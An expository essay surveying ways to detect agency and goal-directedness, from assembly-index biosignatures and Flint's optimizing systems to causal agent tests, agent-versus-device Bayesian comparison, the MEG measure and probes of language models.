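Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’*, answered that the bonds in these clusters are largely covalent and that the clusters are stable enough to study in solution. Crystals up to a millimetre across suggest at least a billion copies. The group acknowledged that ewingite depends on an oxygen-rich environment, which photosynthesis created on Earth, but argued that a lifeless planet could have one too. They also agreed that some threshold may exist, since the mineral clusters' assembly indices appear to stay below 25, while those of some biological molecules are far higher.

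Hazen and colleagues' case against a universal threshold of 15 is the more convincing one. If each material has its own threshold, investigators must sample lifeless examples of that material before using the test, just as archaeologists must study natural breakage in the local rock. This may be very difficult on a planet with unfamiliar chemistry. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) accepts that different materials need different sets of parts and joining rules.

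Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, leaves the mineral question to be settled by measurement. Real crystals contain random defects, so regions that look identical in an idealised drawing may differ, which affects the copy number. This is a fair objection to counting regions of a crystal, but Hazen's clusters are separate units.

Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, tried to make the index easier to measure in space. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate it from simpler mass spectra, like those a probe to Saturn's moon Titan might collect. They used a database with spectra for 32,603 molecules, and the model also worked well on other databases. In tests on simulated data, its accuracy depended on consistent instrument settings. But databases contain molecules that chemists already know,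 so the model might do worse on alien ones, much as a stone classifier might on unfamiliar rock.

### Life and technology together

Marshall and colleagues say that molecules with a high assembly index come from "living (or technological) processes", but the index doesn't distinguish between the two. Yew trees make Taxol, chemists have also made it in the laboratory, and its assembly index is the same in both cases. Assembly theory can therefore help determine whether something other than unguided chemistry produced a molecule, but not whether that was natural selection or a designer.

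Other molecules in the sample could help answer that. Yew bark contains related compounds that the tree makes from the same ingredients as Taxol, while a laboratory batch may contain traces of reagents and intermediate products. The setting also matters. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* (2026) argues that a complex molecule is informative only if the surrounding chemistry could have produced and preserved it, and warns about contamination. If a probe found Taxol on Mars, for example, the probe itself would most likely have carried it from Earth.

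## Testing a process by disturbing it

A molecule, like a chipped stone, is something a process left behind. If the process is still running, an investigator can also disturb it and watch how it responds.

Disturbing a process helps only if the rival explanations predict different responses. If a hidden robot may be guiding a ball down into a valley, moving the ball a metre uphill is useless, because it will roll back down with or without the robot. Putting a barrier in its path is more informative. If the ball gets past the barrier 90% of the time with a robot and 1% of the time without one, getting past it favours a robot by 90 to 1. Stopping at the barrier favours gravity alone by only about 10 to 1, because a robot may be present but too weak to lift the ball.

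### Systems that return to their target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint uses disturbances like these to define an *optimizing system*. Such a system tends to move from any state in a large set, called the *basin of attraction*, into a smaller *target set*, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, for example both the builders and the house, so nobody has to decide beforehand which part is the optimizer.

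Flint's first example, the program for the square root of two, works by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1, calculates the slope of the function there and moves a small step downhill. Each step is:

x → x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004, and after many more steps it settles at about 1.414. Overwriting the estimate with 10 partway through does not change the final answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such an interruption.

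The program printed in Flint's essay has a limited basin, although Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. An estimate of −1 leads to minus the square root of two. An estimate of 0 stays at 0 because the function is flat there. From 100, the next step overshoots to about −3,899, and the one after that to about 237 million. Disturbing a process by different amounts therefore shows how far its basin extends, as well as whether it has one.

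Flint's next example is a group of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint, who replace missing walls as they build a house. Their basin of attraction also has a boundary, because if a disturbance killed the builders or ruined the materials, the system would no longer tend to produce a house.

If someone moves a billiard ball a few centimetres while the balls are in motion, they will probably come to rest in quite different places than they would have otherwise. A satellite pushed into a new orbit likewise stays there. Neither tends to return to where it was heading, so Flint classes neither as an optimizing system.

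A ball in a valley qualifies, because it still reaches the bottom after a push. But it would stop if someone cut it into a cube or put a barrier in its way. Adding a robot to get the ball to the bottom greatly widens the range of obstacles the system can overcome. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since cutting a wire or changing one bit of its memory could disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling.

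### Three ways to compare optimizing systems

One of the three ways Flint compares such systems is by their *robustness*, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. A self-driving car may still reach its destination after someone moves it to another street, but not after someone scrambles critical parts of its code.

*Separability*, which Flint calls duality, is how clearly the system divides into an engine that optimizes and an object it works on. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. A tree has no such clear division. Even its DNA is a poor candidate for the engine, because every cell has a copy and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell.

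*Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but giving a growing tree leaves of a different shape would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

Retargetability distinguishes the robot from gravity most clearly. Reversing a sign in the robot's program could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead, and it would still get past barriers. No change that small will make a valley send balls uphill. A light touch can determine which way a ball falls from a ridge between two valleys, but it doesn't change how the next ball will roll. The robot and gravity differ in robustness only in degree, and a clumsy robot might do worse than a smooth, steep slope. Separability depends on how the system is described, because one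 could call the valley the engine and the ball its object.

However, retargetability does not establish agency, since turning a thermostat's dial gives it a new target. It is also hard to test on an unfamiliar machine. Someone who didn't understand the robot could still put up a barrier, but if they altered its memory, they would break it far more often than redirect it.

### Objections to the definition

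A reviewer of the essay objected that the definition merely redescribes the standard idea of an *attractor*. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Flint acknowledges that the two ideas are very close. The essay gives a satellite's orbit as an example of an attractor, which contradicts its earlier, correct point that a satellite does not return to its old orbit.

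The reviewer's more serious complaint was that attractors leave out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Flint's definition doesn't require this ability, so the reviewer thought it would also cover runaway global warming. Flint does not claim that every optimizing system is an agent, and agreed with another reader that a black hole drawing in a galaxy would count as an optimizing system. Passing a robustness test is therefore evidence that a system is an optimizer in this broad sense, but not necessarily that it is an agent.

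Another reader pointed out that some optimizers have no path to disturb. A program could minimize (x² − 2)² by algebra, finding the points where 4x(x² − 2) is zero and choosing one where the function is lowest. It has no running estimate to correct, so if someone overwrites its answer just before it appears on the screen, the answer will be wrong. The objection is fair because Flint's definition covers steering towards a result but not working out the best answer in one go. An investigator can still experiment on such a program by changing the problem. If it responds to (x² − 3)² with the square root of three, it is not just printing a stored number.

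Whether the target is smaller than the basin depends on how one counts states. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that the comparison makes little sense when there are infinitely many. One can pair every positive number with a different number between 1.41 and 1.42, so in that sense the two sets are the same size. Comparing lengths avoids this problem, but then stretching the scale near the target makes the target look bigger.

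Counting causes trouble even when the number of states is finite. A stored number has 256 possible values if it is 8 bits long and about 18 quintillion if it is 64 bits long. A program that sets the number to zero reduces these to a single value, and the task is no harder in the second case. Yudkowsky's measure is similarly sensitive to the choice of baseline. The choice of target also matters. If the target is "every ball at rest", the billiard balls reach it however someone disturbs them, because friction eventually stops them. An investigator can avoid most of these problems, without measuring the basin, by naming the target before the test and choosing a disturbance for which the rival explanations predict different results.

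### A bottle cap and a liver

The simplest disturbance is to remove the suspected optimizer. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan considers definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, or with something random in its place. A bottle cap meets this condition because water stays in a capped bottle much more reliably than in an open one. Filan's liver also meets it if the quantity is his bank balance. He could not earn anything without a liver, and it is hard to think of a change to it that would make him much richer. But the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in, and it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance.

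Flint's definition excludes the cap for two related reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin is no bigger than the target. And if someone takes a drop out, it doesn't tend to go back in. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. If left undisturbed, it would behave exactly like an ordinary cap. It would behave differently only when someone tried to take it off.

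As for the liver, Flint says that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This mostly avoids the question, because an investigator often needs to know whether a particular part is working towards a particular target. It would help to disturb Filan's income instead, for example by emptying his bank account. His liver would carry on as before. It would respond to a change in his blood chemistry, and his income benefits from that response.

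The removal test can also miss a real optimizer. Filan shows this in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, which adapts a kind of example philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for something even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose one robot is pushing a ball into a valley while another stands ready to take over if it stops. Removing the first robot doesn't change where the ball ends up, even though that robot was doing all the pushing.

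Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that people could recognise an optimizer from its source code without having to run a program that might be dangerous. When he later reviewed the post, he knew of no definition that allowed this.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues propose testing a system by changing the effects of its actions. They define agents as systems that would then adapt their *policy*, the rule by which they choose what to do. They think Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent, and that it isn't clear how retargetability could identify the agent, because interfering with almost any part of the system changes the outcome.

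A thermostat shows how the two definitions differ. If someone opens a window, the thermostat switches on the heater and brings the room back to the right temperature, so the thermostat, heater and room together fit Flint's definition. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is not an agent under the other definition because it does not adapt to the altered heater.

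The thermostat's designers, however, would have made it work the other way round if they had known that the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful behaviour. Training would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the policy is generally fixed once training ends.

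When the test includes the process that created a system, it is harder to tell an agent from natural selection. If soot darkened the trees in a wood, birds would catch more of the pale moths, and after some generations most of the moths might be dark. The population would have adapted to a change in the effects of colour, although no moth had foreseen the change. To tell selection from agency, the investigator has to find out how the adaptation happened. Selection requires some variants to survive or reproduce more than others, whereas an agent that expects a bad result can change its behaviour straight away.

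### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left the other 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

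Choosing left gives the mouse a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese, so it should go right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. If both things change, it should go right again. A mouse that always heads for the side where the cheese usually is would respond correctly to the first change, but not to the other two.

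The mouse must be able to find out about the change before it chooses. Carrying the mouse to the left-hand square after it has set off to the right is an *object-level intervention*, which affects a single occasion and comes too late to influence the choice. The test requires a *mechanism intervention*, which changes the rule that determines what happens, such as how often the cheese is on the right. The experimenter keeps the new rule in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn it, then watches many more to see which policy it has settled on.

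The example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, and these are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. The procedure for finding the agent has four steps:

1. Choose two of these six quantities, hold the other four fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other one changes, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair in both directions. Two of the resulting arrows run to the mouse's policy, from the slipperiness of the ice and from the location of the cheese.
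2. Check whether the mouse is responding to each of these for its own sake. If the cheese becomes equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this example, so the mouse's response to the location of the cheese passes the check.
3. Check whether the response disappears when the mouse's choice has no effect. If the mouse always ends up on the right whatever it chooses, it has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese.
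4. Treat any arrow that passes both checks as running from a goal to a decision. Only the arrow from the location of the cheese passes, so the goal is getting cheese and the decision is which way to go.

The experimenter has found out what the mouse wants without assuming it beforehand, which a score based on a ranking of outcomes cannot do. But even this tiny example has 30 ordered pairs to test, each under various settings of the other four quantities. Kenton and colleagues mention quicker methods that need further assumptions, and suggest the procedure will be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

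### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and goals form a connected group, separate from those of other agents, and include at least one of each.
- Agents always choose the policy that is best for their goals, so they respond correctly to every change.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
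- Only decisions respond to changes in a way that passes both checks.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

The second assumption is unrealistic for a real mouse, which may learn slowly or fail to notice a change. The experimenter also has to choose a change that makes a different policy best. Reducing the mouse's slips from 25% to 10% would reveal nothing, because choosing right would still be best, with a chance of 0.82. The fourth assumption excludes anything that adapts without being an agent, as the population of moths does, so we cannot use the procedure to show that the population is not an agent.

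Kenton and colleagues also describe cases that break the first assumption. If a person and a robot have the same goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent. The procedure can also miss an agent that benefits from its actions only because they influence another agent's policy.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If nobody records the cheese, the procedure will identify the mouse's goal as its position. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a goal or a decision is relative to this choice. The investigator can still get the target wrong, but the mistake is easier to correct than one about a finished object. Once someone adds the cheese as a variable, the experiment will show that the mouse's position was only a means of getting it.

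### Disturbances recorded in a finished object

An archaeologist can't interfere with a knapper's work, but accidental breaks sometimes disturbed it at the time. A flake may snap off short and leave a step on the face of the core, where later flakes struck from the same end tend to stop. A knapper can remove the step by turning the core round and striking from the other end, or by taking off a thicker flake that runs underneath it. Since overlapping scars preserve the order of the blows, an archaeologist can sometimes see both the mistake and the correction.

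A blow from the other end counts as a correction only if such blows are more common after a step than at other times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knappers strike next from the other end 70% of the time after a step, while the next blow to a tumbling stone comes from that end 10% of the time, with or without a step. One apparent correction then has a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of a knapper, and five independent ones together have a ratio of about 17,000. But a step may also change the natural rate. Blows from the blocked end are less likely to detach a flake and leave a scar, so a larger share of the visible scars will come from the other end. The natural rate should therefore be estimated from naturally broken stones that also have steps.

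Repair can happen without an agent. Holes drilled on both sides of a crack in a pot, so that a cord could hold it together, show that someone wanted to keep using the pot. A healed bone shows that the body tends to return to a working state, which is evidence of an optimizing system but not of a decision. Even a chipped crystal can regrow its flat faces if it stays in a saturated solution.

A change in the kind of stone is the closest thing in the archaeological record to a mechanism intervention. Different rocks respond differently to the same blow, so a knapper who switches rocks has a reason to strike differently, while a river can't adjust its blows to suit the rock. The river's flakes would still change in size and shape because the new rock breaks differently, so the archaeologist has to compare the blows themselves, for example through bulb angles like those of the East Turkana flakes.

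## Comparing an agent model with a mechanical model

Suppose someone watches an unfamiliar object move around a maze. They could look for a rule linking what it meets to what it does next, such as "turn left at a wall". They could also guess what it is trying to reach and expect it to take a good route there. If one approach predicts the object's movements much better than the other, that is evidence about how best to describe the object. The observer can gather this evidence without disturbing the object or opening it.

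### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent and expects it to do whatever makes sense given its supposed beliefs and desires. The *physical stance* relies on the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Between these two is the *design stance*, which assumes that the system works as its designers meant it to, as most people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring on time without knowing anything about its circuits. In Dennett's view, we have good reason to credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it.

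*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adapts three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room at the set temperature". The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The intentional stance can therefore be useful even for a system that only reacts.

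### Turning the stances into probabilities

Orseau and colleagues describe a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by what it optimizes. There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so they average over each set to get the probability of the observed behaviour. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability, and Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

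They tested this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can detect only what is in the next cell and remember only its last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, it can meet 24 different situations, so there are 4^24 (about 280 trillion) rules that assign one fixed move to each. The model also allows for devices that sometimes break their rule. The first time a situation arises, it gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all n times it has been in that situation, the model gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time.

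In the agent model, the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons, and each is equally likely to be its goal. It makes a best move except when it errs, and every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the triangle makes T moves in a row that are each the only best move towards some balloon, averaging over the error rates gives those moves a probability of 1/(T + 1).

Suppose the triangle makes ten such moves along a straight corridor. The agent model gives this a probability of 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44, ignoring the other three balloons. The device model gives 1 in 286, because the same situation arises ten times and gets the same response. The likelihood ratio is only 6.5 in favour of an agent. Suppose instead that the way to the balloon passes side alleys and the triangle has to turn. It meets two situations five times each, and in each situation it makes one move three times and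 another move twice. The device model's probability drops to 1 in 313,600, while the agent model's is still 1/44, so the ratio rises to about 7,000. A winding route to a goal is better evidence of an agent than a straight one, because a simple rule is less likely to produce it.

### The paths and their scores

Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better prediction. The odds below follow from their results.

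| Path | Device score | Agent score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | over 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
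| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is much stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta balloon. This is because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would have been very unlikely to get there even slowly.

The agent model included only the four balloons as goals, so it could not account for an agent that wants to avoid walls, which the wall-following path could suggest. The printed scores for this path imply odds of about 110 billion to 1 in favour of a device. The paper's stated posterior probability implies much lower odds, but it still strongly favours a device.

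For the path that changes direction, the result depends on which agents the model allows. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the score is 92.14, and the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the odds for the same path favoured an agent.

The random path has a 92% posterior probability of coming from a device only because the method compares just two explanations. A model that picks each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either model and beats the device model by about 20 to 1. An investigator should therefore also check whether the better of the two models predicts well.

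These verdicts describe the behaviour, not its cause. An experimenter can steer the triangle along any path, and if they steered it in circles, the method would still favour a device.

### Choosing priors for rules and goals

The grid has few goals and simple devices, but an unfamiliar machine might follow any rule. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each possible device a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of a program describing it. This prior favors devices with short programs, the same preference that underlies Kolmogorov complexity.

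A device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only as many extra bits as the planner does. This puts a fixed limit on how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. A prior that also penalises slow programs weakens this limit, because planning takes a lot of computation. But the agent model isn't penalised for the computation its own planning takes, so almost everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. That might work, but they give no reason for doubling the length rather than, say, tripling it, and the choice could decide a close case.

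### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that they serve a particular utility function.

To make predictions from a utility function, they need a model of an agent that pursues it imperfectly. For each level of expected utility that the agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This policy has the maximum entropy, and it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For a single decision, the probability of choosing d after observing s is:

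P_β(d | s) = e^(β × U(d, s)) / Σ e^(β × U(d′, s))

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of the choice, and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β represents competence. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it makes the best choice more and more reliably. MEG is the average advantage of the best-fitting model over random guessing:

MEG = maximum over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(d | s) − log(1/k)]

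The average is over the system's actual behaviour, the sum is over its decisions, and k is the number of options at each one.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. Then:

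MEG = 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. In bits, the first mouse scores 0.28 and this one scores 1. If the first mouse faced the choice 100 times, we would expect about 28 bits of evidence for this model over random choice.

Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. The score is zero if the system can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with β at minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make such scores negative. But the unsigned version suits an investigator who wants to know whether a result is an accident, because a mouse that misses the cheese every time is not choosing at random.

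MEG makes only part of Orseau and colleagues' comparison, because its baseline is random choice rather than the best mechanical rule. A high score is therefore evidence against random behaviour, but not against a simple mechanical explanation. For example, a thermostat that always switches on the heater when the room is cold can get the highest possible score for keeping the room warm, although the rule "if cold, heat" predicts its behaviour equally well.

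### When the utility function is unknown

If a system's utility function is unknown, the investigator can try a set of them and keep the highest score. This is easy for the mouse, which can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent.

However, if the set includes goals about the system's own actions, the investigator can look at any fixed pattern of behaviour and then choose a goal that fits it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as the squares that an agent visits. They note that penalising complicated utility functions would be another solution. Orseau and colleagues average over goals, which has a similar effect because adding goals lowers the prior of each one. Taking the highest score carries no such penalty, so a large set of goals can make a small sample of behaviour look more purposeful than it is.

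MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in a small simulation called CliffWorld. An agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff, and 30% of the time wind blows it one square closer to the edge. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each cliff square and loses 1 for every other square. They calculated the best policies for goals that covered one to four squares, then scored each policy with the true reward and with the best utility function that a neural network could find.

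| Squares in the goal | Score with the true reward | Score with the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A bigger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is generally weaker evidence of purpose. The fitted utility kept a high score because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which made its goal look narrower than it was. An investigator who trusted the best fit would have got the goal wrong. When the goal is a single square, the fitted utility scores lower than the true one, probably because the search missed the best utility function, since the method guarantees only a lower bound.

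They also scored policies that sometimes departed from the best move. When the policies did so 10% of the time, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the fitted utility scored 26.1. This is probably because, in MEG's model, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than mistakes that lose little, whereas these policies were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes regardless of how much reward they lose, so that model would have fitted these policies better. A low score can therefore mean that the investigator has the right goal but the wrong idea of how the system makes mistakes.

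MEG also depends on which situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them into different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after changes to the environment, which the causal definition of agents also uses, to separate real goals from ones that fit the system's behavior only in familiar conditions.

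### Reading beliefs and goals into any process

A model that uses the true layout of a maze assumes that the agent knows that layout. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop this assumption. They start with a complete description of how a system would respond, perhaps with some randomness, to every sequence of inputs. They then look for an imaginary environment, with a success condition, in which those responses would give the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The imaginary environment represents the system's beliefs, and the success condition is its goal.

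Every system has at least one reading on which its behaviour is optimal. If success is equally likely whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal, so this reading fits a rock as well as a mouse. It is trivial because it can't be used to predict anything. A stricter requirement is that the observed behaviour be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has a reading that meets this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that its responses involve no chance.

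Any deterministic system is the only optimal choice in an environment where the slightest departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A falling stone can therefore be modelled as an agent that believes it can succeed only by falling exactly as it does. A system that responds at random can't be the only optimal choice, because it is a mixture of deterministic systems, and if the mixture is optimal, each of those systems must be optimal too.

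Random behaviour can be the unique best policy for an agent with a poor memory. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a road but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. A driver who always turns off leaves too early, and one who never turns off misses both exits. Tossing a coin at each exit works 1 time in 4, which is the best such a driver can do.

### Why several readings may fit

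A mouse that goes right may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the right, or may want to avoid cheese and believe the cheese is on the left. If we observe only the mouse's choice, the likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and beliefs.

McGregor and colleagues give a subtler example. Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once. There is a 90% chance that it succeeds at the first step and ends up in situation X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it fails and ends up in situation Y, where action B would bring its first success. The system can't tell X from Y. It should choose B, because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded. An observer could say that the system believes it is in Y, or that it knows it is probably in X and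 doesn't care about succeeding twice. Both readings predict the same behaviour at every later step.

Knowing either an agent's goal or its beliefs makes it much easier to infer the other. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that respond well to many changes in their surroundings. Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible and has two treatments. The doctor thinks one cures 90% of people who have a certain gene and 20% of those who don't, while the other cures half of both groups. The doctor should switch to the first treatment when the share of patients with the gene rises above 3/7, or about 43%. An observer who sees where the doctor switches learns one equation relating the doctor's estimates, and further changes supply more equations. If the observer knows the goal and the agent always responds perfectly, enough such tests reveal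 the agent's whole causal model of the things that affect success. They don't show how the agent stores that model, or even that it has a separate model inside it.

In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues question whether agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents as Orseau and colleagues propose. They are right that an agent could produce any deterministic behaviour, so behaviour can never prove that a system is not an agent. But Orseau and colleagues already accept that every system can be described both as an agent and as a mechanism, and they compare how probable each description makes the behaviour. If a stone is described as an agent whose goal is to fall exactly as it does, the goal has to include the whole path, so a prior that favours short descriptions makes that description very improbable. McGregor and colleagues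 accept that such explanations are rarely useful, and that their framework can't yet pick out the better ones.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, and they support this with several cases that are problematic for MEG.

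In one case the maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random counts as optimal. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG is zero when there is no cheese, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This objection misreads the score, which measures evidence. A score of zero means that we can't tell from this maze whether the mouse wants cheese. MEG is also zero in the black hole case if we record only whether the mouse falls in, because all routes lead to the same result.

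Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. In the original maze, the mouse would move the same way with any of these goals, which is another case of equifinality. Replacing the cheese with yellow wax or a different food would distinguish some of the goals but not all of them, since one can always invent a finer distinction. But the same is true of most scientific hypotheses, and an investigator usually needs to separate only the goals that matter for the next prediction.

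Another example has two mice in one maze, each of which must guess what the other will do. Modelling this properly can take more computation than anyone has. This seriously limits the use of MEG on groups in practice, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the observer, just as the difficulty of calculating the weather doesn't show that the weather depends on who is watching it.

Rajcic and Søgaard remain open to using the measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They also recommend watching how purposeful behaviour develops in simulations containing several agents. Such simulations would provide useful evidence, but someone would still have to decide which patterns to count as purposeful.

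### Whether one must look inside

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency. The best poker player can lose through bad luck, and systems that perform equally well may work quite differently inside. They also think it circular to define agency by behaviour and then use behaviour to detect it.

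The poker example is a stronger objection to judging players by their winnings than to MEG, which scores a player's choices given what the player could see, so bad luck doesn't lower the score of a good decision. Kagan and colleagues also mention that agents that keep as many options open as possible can perform as well as agents that maximize a reward. But they add that the agents that keep options open behave in much more varied ways, so someone who recorded the behaviour as well as the final score could tell the two kinds apart.

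They propose a necessary condition for agency based on how a system processes information:

- A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory.
- A Class II system has an internal state that depends on past inputs, but its rule for transforming inputs is fixed.
- A Class III system also changes that rule as a result of its own activity.

They write the simplest Class III system as:

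R_t = T_t[I_t] + noise, and T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

I is the input, R is the response, T is the rule that connects them, and G is how the rule changes. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostatic switch and two kinds of *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. The ordinary memristor settles into the same loop of voltage and current on every cycle. In the adaptive version, the loop drifts because the device's sensitivity changes with its recent activity. The results clearly separate the three systems, but the tests compare inputs with outputs under a chosen signal. They therefore support probing a system's behaviour carefully more than they support examining its internal workings.

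The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on the description. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity follows fixed equations, so one could call it another part of the internal state and say that the complete rule never changes. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, though both just switch on and off. It also seems odd that an adaptive memristor meets the condition while a program that plays brilliantly with a fixed rule does not.

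Looking inside a system can still provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. If two systems would respond identically to every possible input, no behavioural test can separate them. In practice, an investigator sees only a few responses, and knowing the mechanism may help predict the rest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also points out that a system may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, so it combines behavioural tests with probes of the system's internal representations.

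Such a probe can recognise how a model was trained without detecting a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier on the internal activity of a language model to distinguish copies adjusted using feedback on every word fragment in a text from copies adjusted using feedback on only one. The classifier could still tell the two kinds apart, with some noise, after Xu and Rivera repeated the training on a different set of mathematics problems. They treat sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness because, in simple decision problems, infrequent rewards favour planning further ahead.

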